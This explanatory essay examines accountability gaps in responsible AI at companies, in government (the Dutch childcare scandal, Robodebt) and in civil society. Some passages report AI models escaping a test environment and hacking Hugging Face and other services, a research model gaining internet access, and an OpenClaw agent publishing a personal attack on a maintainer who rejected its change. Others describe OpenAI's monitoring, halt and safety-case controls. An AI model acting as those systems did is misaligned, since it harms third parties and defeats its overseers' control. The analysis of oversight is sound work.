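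Critics often accuse companies of "ethics washing", which means faking or exaggerating an interest in ethics. That accusation requires evidence of what people intended, not just a gap between policy and practice. But the gap can become deception if executives learn that ethics reviews change nothing and keep advertising them.

From outside, a company that is slow to implement its ethics policy can look the same as one that keeps the policy separate from its decisions. A company that adopts a policy in January may need until December to train its reviewers, and a visitor in March would find the same gap as at Birch. To tell the difference, she would have to come back later or ask whether anyone has a budget and a deadline for closing the gap. She could also look for cases where following the policy cost the company money, such as a review that delayed a profitable launch, because they show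 that the policy affects decisions.

A policy that a company adopts for show can still become useful. Employees can quote it at their managers, and a reviewer hired to reassure customers may take the job seriously.

### Ethics entrepreneurs

Ali and colleagues studied people in this position. They conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They called these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to win support for new practices they had no authority to require.

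Most product teams were friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date or someone asked for evidence. One intern at a company that made its money from users' engagement had to look for proof that slowing its product down would cost less than the harm it prevented. He never saw such proof while he was there, so the company kept favouring engagement. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked for a pass mark ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), but often none existed.

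Frequent reorganisations also made it harder to build on earlier work. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganisations are especially hard on people who work by persuasion, because they have to build a new relationship with each new product manager. A rule requiring a reviewer's signature would still apply after the manager changed.

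When employees responsible for ethics lack authority, they also take on risk that would otherwise fall on the company. Dave, as the researchers call him, had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer. He realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to notice it and might have to become a whistleblower, with "really no protections in place". He left the company. A reviewer with formal power to stop a release would also have made enemies, but stopping it would have been part of her job, whereas Dave would have had to act outside his role.

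Interviewees thought this risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. The sample is too small to measure how much greater the risk was.

The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore leave out the most secretive employers. One of its four authors worked at Google Research. Separately, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. Six people are too few to generalise from, but an ethics team can hardly influence product managers who don't know it exists.

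### Minimum viable ethics

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). They asked separately whether ethics staff had established new practices and whether those practices changed products, so the study helps distinguish the two kinds of decoupling.

Ethics staff had introduced release procedures, documentation requirements and reusable tools, but they still relied heavily on personal contacts. One interviewee's team had managers, engineers and designers "but we didn't have a product", so its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. They often ended up working with teams that were already interested in fairness and had time to spare, which weren't necessarily the teams whose products carried the most risk.

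The practices had much less effect on what companies built. Ethics staff were most successful when they could argue that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve the product. The title adapts the start-up term "minimum viable product", which means the simplest version of a product worth releasing. "Minimum viable ethics" is the part of ethics that a company will accept because it also serves another purpose.

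At Birch, the low ranking of women over fifty would qualify, because it is a legal risk and a defect. Suppose the company also plans a feature that predicts the lowest salary each applicant would accept. The feature is accurate, customers want it, and the lawyers see no problem. The reviewer thinks it is exploitative, but she can't call it a bug or a breach of the law, so she has nothing to bargain with.

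The interviews took place before many of the compulsory reviews and specialist roles that Deng and colleagues later found, so both studies are best read as accounts of an earlier period. Whether such formal arrangements solve the problem is still disputed. Many of Ali's interviewees hoped that AI ethics would become as established as privacy and security, but Ahlawat and colleagues cite research by Waldman that suggests privacy is a cautionary example. He found that companies had created privacy departments and extensive paperwork but kept the staff away from product decisions, so their work ended up serving corporate surveillance.

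Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that both kinds of decoupling help to explain why responsible AI often fails in practice. He added that practitioners can act as entrepreneurs, who push for new practices, or as custodians, who keep things as they are. An experienced engineer can be a custodian without opposing ethics. For example, telling a new colleague that fairness checks are "for the other team" keeps an old practice going, much as Giddens described. A review like this can show that the explanation fits many studies, but the weaknesses of those studies also weaken its conclusions.

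### Accountability across suppliers

Decoupling is easier still when several companies build a system together. Suppose Birch uses another company's language model to summarise applicants' CVs, and a supermarket buys the finished software. The model tends to leave out part-time jobs, and Birch's own program then marks people down for gaps in their employment. The model's developer tested the summaries and Birch tested the ranking, but neither found anything wrong. A woman who worked part-time for ten years appears to have been unemployed, and the supermarket doesn't interview her.

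If she complains, the supermarket can point to Birch, Birch can point to the developer, and the developer can point to terms of use that make customers responsible for testing. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, cite a 2023 paper by Widder and Nafus, among others, for the argument that accountability gets lost in such chains. Each boundary between companies adds trade secrets, missing documentation and someone else to blame. One engineer they interviewed compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

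All three companies could have sincere ethics programmes, but each would cover its own part, and nobody would have the task of testing the combination. A contract could assign that task to Birch, but Birch would need information from the developer to do it. A much larger developer can probably set the terms and refuse to provide it.

### Whether some gaps are built in

Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements nobody can be held accountable, however hard people try. They call this "constitutive" unaccountability. In their view, being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because an institution has to confer the status on somebody capable of filling the role. If no such person exists, nobody can be accountable.

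They developed the idea from 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and other AI professionals, originally conducted for a broader project. They listed 20 conditions that undermine accountability, each with a diagnostic question. Some, such as "nominal responsibility" (responsibility without authority), resemble the gaps described earlier. People who build AI systems often don't know that ethical standards for their work exist, a condition that appeared in the interviews but in none of the papers.

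Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-sounding identity, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case.

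That number is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose an unusually autonomous system and a notorious incident, and relied on three public sources. The word "constitutive" also fits the case badly, because the maintainer could have found the operator in an afternoon if the law had required people to register their agents.

The broader argument has a similar difficulty. A court can't make a program feel remorse, so a program is a poor candidate for being held accountable, but a law could still make any of the people who designed it, sold it or switched it on pay for the damage. Nguyen and colleagues accept this, though they describe it as relocating accountability rather than restoring it, a distinction that might not matter to the victim.

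Their more useful claim is that gaps differ in what it takes to close them. If a task has been assigned to nobody, a company can assign it under its existing rules. Other gaps need new laws or different incentives, which the people who benefit from the current arrangement will resist. If Birch's contract lets the model's developer refuse all questions, Birch's reviewer can't close the gap by working harder.

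### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a company's commitments affect its decisions. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* had an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards for the company's most capable models. OpenAI's leaders could approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw their decisions.

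In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, described the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in August. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

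These measures affected OpenAI's core work and took up time and computing power, so they were more than ceremonial. They were also reactive, like much of the ethics work that Rakova and colleagues found in 2019. OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had said in August that it was still moving work to more secure environments. If the model was already in one, the new controls failed at their purpose, which would be means-ends decoupling. If it had not yet been moved, the problem was slow implementation.

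During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines ask for a second person to write a dissent report looking for flaws in each case, and for the training team to answer it. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

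In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by its staff, and release. A model must pass a review before moving from each stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### The dismissals in October

On 9 October, between these two announcements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

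OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

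Both sides could be partly right. A company that trains dangerous models has good reasons to restrict what employees share, and enforcing a reasonable rule can still frighten people whose work involves informing outsiders. An outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy said, and how OpenAI had treated employees who broke it for reasons unrelated to safety to judge whether the company's promise of openness to evaluators was decoupled from its conduct. A company may have legitimate reasons to keep such records private, but it is then asking others to trust its side of a dispute.

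Accountability was also lopsided. The researchers answered to OpenAI, which could and did end their employment. They could appeal to oversight groups inside the company or to the public, which could ask OpenAI for its reasons but not compel it to give them. The researchers held official safety roles, so a formal role doesn't remove the personal risk that Ali's interviewees described.

### Which gaps the changes narrow

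Several of OpenAI's changes correspond to one of the four accountability gaps.

| Change | Gap it narrows | What outsiders would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A senior leader is responsible for each run's safety case, and it counts in performance reviews | Nobody has the task | Whether a poor safety case has ever cost a leader a bonus or promotion |
| Each senior reviewer can veto a training run | Someone has the task but not the authority | How often reviewers have used the veto, and what happened to them afterwards |
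| The board's safety committee and auditors get access to safety cases | Nobody has to answer to a forum | What they asked, and what the company withheld |
| Outside assessors work inside the company | Nobody has to answer to a forum | Whether they could publish a damaging finding over the company's objection |

The veto is the biggest formal change. Under the 2025 framework, leaders could reject the safety group's advice, whereas now the head of safety alone should be able to stop a run. How much power this gives her depends on whether the chief executive can overrule or replace her. The person who writes the dissent report has no veto, so he still has to persuade someone who does.

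Under another rule, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time. This reverses the default at the Thursday release meeting, where a product went ahead if nobody spoke up. Staff could still defeat the rule by acknowledging alerts without investigating them, as a clerk who has to approve 400 orders an hour might.

OpenAI also announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols for this work cover disputes, conversations with staff and publication. METR had already reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps, a finding the company might not have published by itself.

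The fourth gap, that the forum can't impose consequences, remains the widest. Inside OpenAI, a veto or a bad performance review is a sanction. The outside assessors rely mainly on publicity, and companies can often tolerate criticism. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

At least one decision suggests that safety concerns can affect what OpenAI sells. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported that the company abandoned the release of a new model in September because of such concerns. A decision like this is better evidence of their influence than a policy, though one case can't show whether OpenAI should have stopped other releases too.

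### Anthropic's arrangements

Other developers make similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability as a feature these policies share. Accountability here means internal and external oversight of whether a company follows its policy.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave more authority to a named person than OpenAI's framework of the same year did. It created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether safeguards were good enough, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. Anthropic's policy also let staff report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously and provided a route to the board for complaints about the officer.

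On paper, Anthropic had matched authority more closely to responsibility before OpenAI adopted individual vetoes. But a person who approves decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints about breaches must judge some of her own work. OpenAI's later guidelines divide these duties among more people and require a written dissent, which makes it less likely that everyone overlooks the same flaw. However, when several executives can each stop a run, any of them may assume that a colleague has read the safety case more carefully.

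## Governments: who answers for automated decisions

A job applicant whom Birch's software rejects can apply to an employer that doesn't use it, but a parent can't switch to another tax office if hers wrongly demands that she repay a childcare benefit.

Partly for this reason, the law restricts governments more than companies. A company may turn down a customer for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, but an official needs a legal basis for each decision and usually has to let the person challenge it. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, adds that companies tend to treat responsible AI as a matter of managing risk, whereas governments also have constitutional and democratic obligations. In parliamentary systems, a minister answers to parliament for what her department does, even if she knew nothing about it. An agency that buys an AI system from a company keeps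 all these duties, though it may have no contractual right to see how the system works.

Public agencies must therefore answer to more bodies than companies do, including courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and parliaments. Yet agencies in the Netherlands and Australia made unlawful demands on huge numbers of people for years while most of these bodies were operating normally.

### The problem of many hands

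Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, applies the problem of many hands to government. The problem arises when so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible. One official drafts a proposal, another estimates its cost, a lawyer comments on part of it, a minister signs it along with fifty other proposals, and a programmer turns it into software. If the result harms people, each contributor can truthfully say that they could not have caused the harm alone.

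One response is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson, an American political theorist, accepts that a department may have to pay compensation, but he objects to blaming only the department, because then all its members are equally to blame or none are. He is also sceptical of leaders who "take responsibility", because they typically suffer few consequences and the search for others at fault often ends.

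Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped to cause it and they didn't act under compulsion or in ignorance. This test works better when investigators describe the outcome narrowly. For example, perhaps nobody caused an oil spill single-handedly, but somebody skipped a particular safety check. Ignorance isn't always an excuse, because some failures are so common that any competent official should expect them.

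Even so, the harm may be greater than everyone's individual faults put together. Thompson therefore proposes that after a failure, governments appoint specific people to watch for defects in an organisation's structure and get them fixed. If those people neglect the task, it will be clear whom to blame. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. His proposal also depends on officials telling these overseers the truth.

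### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, after a scandal over organised benefit fraud, politicians demanded a tougher approach. The authority could already reclaim the entire year's benefit if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the fees. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a mother with receipts for only €1,900 of her €2,000 share would have to repay the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

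The authority also used a model that learned from earlier applications and scored new ones for risk. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a use of data that the Dutch Data Protection Authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Caseworkers examined the applications with the highest scores, but they couldn't see why the system had flagged a family. A caseworker who knows only that a file is "high risk" will probably look for a problem, and these caseworkers could often find one because even a missing receipt counted.

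The model influenced which families came under scrutiny, and the repayment rule determined what a small mistake cost them. If the authority had removed nationality from the model, caseworkers would have checked a different group of families, but those families would still have had to repay €10,000 over a missing €100. Investigators also did serious harm without the model. In one case they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. The model gave caseworkers a score without a reason, and it subjected more people without Dutch nationality to this harsh treatment.

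In 2017 a lawyer at the authority, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had treated these families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of her memo only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry criticised officials, ministers, the courts and parliament itself.

Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and he returned as prime minister afterwards. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which was paid from public funds. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state has immunity. The institutions accepted blame, but the people who wrote the rules, chose the model's inputs or ignored the memo faced no criminal penalty.

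### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme used simple automated income averaging, not AI. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI, but a national research body warned that the data might not be good enough.

The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

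Before Robodebt, officials could use their legal powers to get welfare recipients' payslips or bank statements. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find these themselves, sometimes years later. If they didn't, the department used an average of their income and raised a debt, even if its letter had never reached them, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains.

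### How the scheme survived its critics

In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation" (quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). The proposal still reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015, with no mention of averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging.

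By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, which led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate. Human Services paused the scheme for improvements and then resumed it. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

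Tribunals ruled against averaging numerous times, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a ruling on one person's debt didn't oblige the department to stop sending letters to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later recommended publishing important rulings of this kind and alerting senior officials to them.

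Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's problems. According to royal commission findings published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department paid the full contract price without receiving the final report, although PwC had largely written it. The anti-corruption commission did not find that the head of the department had acted corruptly. A department can therefore pay for outside advice and still have no written findings to act on.

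In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the Australian government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful, and in November it stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later cancelled the debts and repaid the money. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some mothers told the commission that their sons or daughters had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

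### What automation added

Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), called Robodebt "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". The royal commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. These statements are compatible. People chose to average incomes, to make recipients disprove the result, and to go ahead despite the legal advice. An official with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but not on the scale of the 866,857 interventions assumed in the department's plans.

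Murray, Cheong and Paterson point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. Anyone who has had casual work knows that average income over a year is a poor guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Better explanations of the algorithm would not have been enough, because several of the officials involved already understood the problem.

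The organisational causes resemble those in companies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and pressure to meet an unrealistic timetable. Staff told the Australian Public Service Commission about workplaces where managers saw criticism as delay. Many also cited their compliance with security and procurement rules as evidence that they had behaved ethically, but few had considered whether it was fair to ask people who lacked records to disprove a debt.

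### Who was sanctioned

The Australian Public Service Commission supported inquiries into 16 current and former officials and found that 12 had breached the code of conduct, 97 times in all. It could recommend sanctions only for those who still worked in the public service. Four received penalties ranging from a reprimand to demotion, and a fifth retired before receiving one. Former officials must disclose the finding for five years if they apply to return and are asked about it. For several of them, the recommended penalty might have been dismissal had they still been employed.

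According to ACOSS, a national welfare organisation, two former heads of department accounted for 25 of the breaches. So officials could escape the strongest sanction by leaving, which is often easier for senior people with other career options or a pension.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had retired. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions they had made to investigators.

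The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The royal commission had interpreted an early brief to him as a warning that averaging would need new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he had relied on later papers, in which officials left out the need for legislation. His portfolio contained 51 proposals and was one of many before the committee in the weeks before the budget.

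No minister can realistically check 51 proposals line by line, so ministerial responsibility is a weak safeguard against a false statement in one of them. The minister answers to parliament for the scheme even if officials were at fault, and those officials don't answer to parliament in the same way. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps here. The question "Who caused Robodebt?" has no single answer, but investigators could establish who told Social Services that the scheme would not use averaging, although this took them until 2026.

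### Symbolic governance

Both cases became famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how governments usually manage AI. Peters looked for broader evidence in a systematic review that narrowed 682 records to 24 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI in government.

Barriers identified in the studies included cultural resistance (18 studies), a lack of technical and ethical skills (17), legal constraints (14) and poor data (11). Institutional support helped in 17 studies, and dedicated funding in 15. Concrete safeguards came up less often: standards in eight studies, ethics boards in four, and impact assessments and audits in two each. Eight studies mentioned no specific mechanism. Fourteen discussed involving the public or other affected groups, but mostly as a principle.

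Peters concluded that much of this governance is symbolic. Governments adopt ethics boards and standards that make them look responsible but seldom connect these boards and standards to decisions, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Companies do this too, but a government that does it may be neglecting a legal duty as well as its own promise.

The conclusion is plausible, but the review supports it only indirectly. Peters did not examine how fully agencies applied the safeguards, and a study that doesn't mention an audit may be about something else. Some of the review's figures also conflict. It reports that 18 of the 24 studies used ethical alignment to evaluate AI, but also that more than half reported no evaluation criteria. Its most useful finding may be how little anyone has measured outcomes. Ten studies covered systems in full use, and only ten of the 24 reported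 any outcome, with nine reporting partial success and one reporting failure.

### Officers, assessments and registers

Governments have begun to name people responsible for AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American federal agencies to keep or appoint chief AI officers. It gave the agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect someone's access to benefits. The safeguards include testing before use, a written impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal.

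This assigns a task that might otherwise belong to nobody. But the chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard with a written justification. The White House described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and an official whose success depends on spreading AI through an agency has a reason to grant waivers. Thompson's overseer would need to be someone else, or someone else would at least need to check the officer's waivers.

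The United Kingdom has relied more on a public register. Since February 2024, central departments have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared by January. That number looks low for a whole government, but outsiders cannot calculate the compliance rate without knowing how many tools departments use. A person who receives a letter from an unregistered system also cannot tell that a record is missing.

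Australia's reforms after Robodebt deal more with officials than with software. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the government had carried out the royal commission's recommendations on legal advice to Cabinet and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. Proposals must now state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. This rule would have made it harder in 2015 to hide the advice of November 2014, though an official could still have misled the lawyers about the scheme.

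Progress on regulating automated decisions is less clear. The royal commission recommended only that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government agreed to consider both, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported, but it could do so without changing anything. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

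### Whether a human reviewer closes the gap

The Dutch case suggests that having an official check every decision may not be enough to prevent another Robodebt, because caseworkers there did examine the files that the model flagged. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes systems that make a decision from those that recommend one to a person, but the difference matters little if the person has no practical way to disagree.

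A reviewer first needs time. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 866,857 planned interventions would have taken about 433,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly 250 people working full-time for a year. The government could have afforded this short check, because it expected to save about A$1 billion, or over A$1,150 per intervention. Obtaining old payslips from employers would have taken much longer. It would also have shown that many of the debts didn't exist, and so removed much of the saving that justified the scheme.

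Reviewers can do little with extra time unless they also have the right information. In the example, a reviewer who saw only the woman's tax record would divide A$26,000 by 26, correctly get A$1,000, and confirm the debt. To find the error, the reviewer would need the dates when the woman worked. Dutch caseworkers needed to know why the model had flagged a family and how reliable such flags were. Their managers could also have mixed some randomly chosen applications with the flagged ones without saying which were which, so that receiving a file was no longer a sign of guilt. This would also have shown whether the model found errors more often than random selection did.

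Finally, reviewers need the authority to cancel individual debts, and someone must also be able to suspend the rule that produces them. A Dutch caseworker who thought it absurd to reclaim €10,000 over €100 could not fix the problem by correcting the file, because the demand came from the tax authority's reading of the law. Caseworkers see one family at a time and will seldom have the power to suspend a rule, so they need a way to report patterns to someone who can stop the system. The royal commission recommended better channels for feedback from frontline staff and said that managers should respond to it.

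A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority can make accountability worse. Her signature suggests that somebody considered the case, and if the decision turns out to be wrong, her superiors can blame her for missing it. She becomes another of Thompson's many hands, and probably the most junior. An agency that relies on human review should therefore hold the manager who sets the reviewer's caseload responsible for whether the review works.

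A low rate of overruled decisions could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers approve everything. The agency can test which is true by secretly adding invented cases, some with known errors and a few with decisions that are correct under the rules but clearly unjust. It can then count how many the reviewers catch and how many they report to someone who can change the rule.

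## Civil society: ethical purpose without settled accountability

Charities, campaign groups and other civil society organisations have no shareholders, and many exist to protect the people a carelessly built AI system would hurt most. If the profit motive were the only reason for weak ethics work, these organisations should do it well, so they can show whether a sincere ethical purpose is enough. The test is imperfect because charities still have to raise money, and a staff shortage can delay a privacy check there as easily as in a start-up.

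### One purpose, different harms

For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel of the University of Bath interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Some systems link administrative and financial records, some score companies' suppliers for forced labour risk, and others let exploited people ask for help. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026. All the interviewees wanted to stop exploitation. They came from law enforcement, companies, research and survivor support, and four worked at least partly in civil society.

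Do-Ngoc and Carmel followed ethical concerns through four moments and found that concerns got lost at every one. In perception, someone recognises a concern. In judgement, they weigh it against other things. In situated action, they act on it or find that they can't. In socio-technical materialisation, the concern becomes part of the system's design or the rules around it.

People recognised different harms from the start. A programme lead at a nonprofit ran a chatbot for people who might be exploited, and worried that an abuser watching the screen might see any trace of a conversation. A developer of investigative software wanted such traces because they lead to victims, and thought privacy should give way wherever people were being exploited. When asked whether demographic indicators might lead to racial profiling, someone with a background in police investigations replied, "I don't know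 how much more to add to that, sorry." Do-Ngoc and Carmel think this person had no established way of discussing the problem. That is plausible, but one awkward answer is weak evidence of what this person could perceive.

The paper explains these differences through four "moral economies", sets of shared values and obligations by which people tell good work from careless or harmful work. They centre on protecting victims from exposure, finding hidden exploitation, managing companies' risks, and making sure that data represent people properly. Interviewees' workplaces didn't determine which of these mattered to them. One researcher who built tools for police and border forces wanted the tools to be useful, but also objected that prioritising only women and children would mean men could never count as highly vulnerable.

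Some people recognised a harm but couldn't act on it. An academic building a forced-labour risk tool for shipping wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for this. The academic lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished. Others passed the responsibility to someone else. A software engineer held that ethics was a matter for whoever applied a technology, and the investigative developer left the final decision to the courts. But courts review only the cases brought to them, which don't include everyone the software wrongly flagged.

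People handled ethics better where they had time and authority. The nonprofit's chatbot has no user accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, and resets after two hours of inactivity. A researcher at an international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with the police because their unit's official job was protection. Other work didn't last, and one interviewee described tools that nobody kept working on after staff left.

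The shipping project is the clearest evidence that practice can be weak without a profit motive. Profit did matter elsewhere in the study, since an interviewee who worked on supply-chain software said most companies acted only under pressure from investors. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed one or two people from each kind of workplace, so they can't separate the effect of a workplace from that of a personality. They also relied on what people said about their own work and interviewed no survivors.

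### Whether there is a gap between principle and practice

Researchers often describe weak AI ethics work as a gap between principle and practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) offers five explanations for the gap, including the divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools, and proposes impact assessments to close it.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel object that the phrase assumes an organisation settles its principles first and then carries them out well or badly. Their interviewees often worked out what a principle required while building something. One team was making a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation and had to decide whether to collect photographs, which would help distinguish workers with similar names. Frontline practitioners were in favour, but the team decided that photographs could do too much harm, and in doing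 so it decided what protecting workers meant in that project. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, reached a similar view after fieldwork in three start-ups, where people kept revising their principles and practices together.

This is right about open-ended principles such as privacy, but not about specific promises. If Birch promises that a reviewer will see every release and the reviewer misses one, there is a gap in the ordinary sense.

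The objection is weaker against the idea of an accountability gap. Such a gap can exist even if no one has settled what privacy means, and a forum can ask a team to justify how it interpreted a principle as well as whether it obeyed a rule. Do-Ngoc and Carmel themselves want developers to record which concerns they considered, whose interests they put first, who decided and why. This record would also cover decisions to leave something out. An auditor who examined only the finished screening tool would not learn that the team had considered photographs.

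But the objection does count against the assumption that any forum will recognise a harm. Superiors who share an investigator's outlook will ask about the victims the software missed and may never ask about profiling. The harm could then go unmentioned even though the investigator has the task, the authority and a duty to explain. Who sits in the forum therefore matters. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* accepts that people always narrow a principle when they put it into practice, and suggests asking how easily the narrowing can be reversed and how responsive it is to outsiders' complaints.

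### To whom a charity answers

Writers on humanitarian aid distinguish "upward" accountability to donors from "downward" accountability to aid recipients, as PRIO's *Broadening the Concept of Humanitarian Accountability* explains. Charities also answer to their boards and, less formally, to partner organisations.

These forums can make incompatible demands. Suppose a charity runs a chatbot for people who may have been trafficked. The foundation that funds it wants to know how many users reached safety. The board fears a lawsuit if the chatbot gives bad advice, so it wants to keep the conversations for review. The police, who work with the charity, want leads. The users need the charity to keep no records, because records would put them at risk, but without records the charity cannot satisfy the other three.

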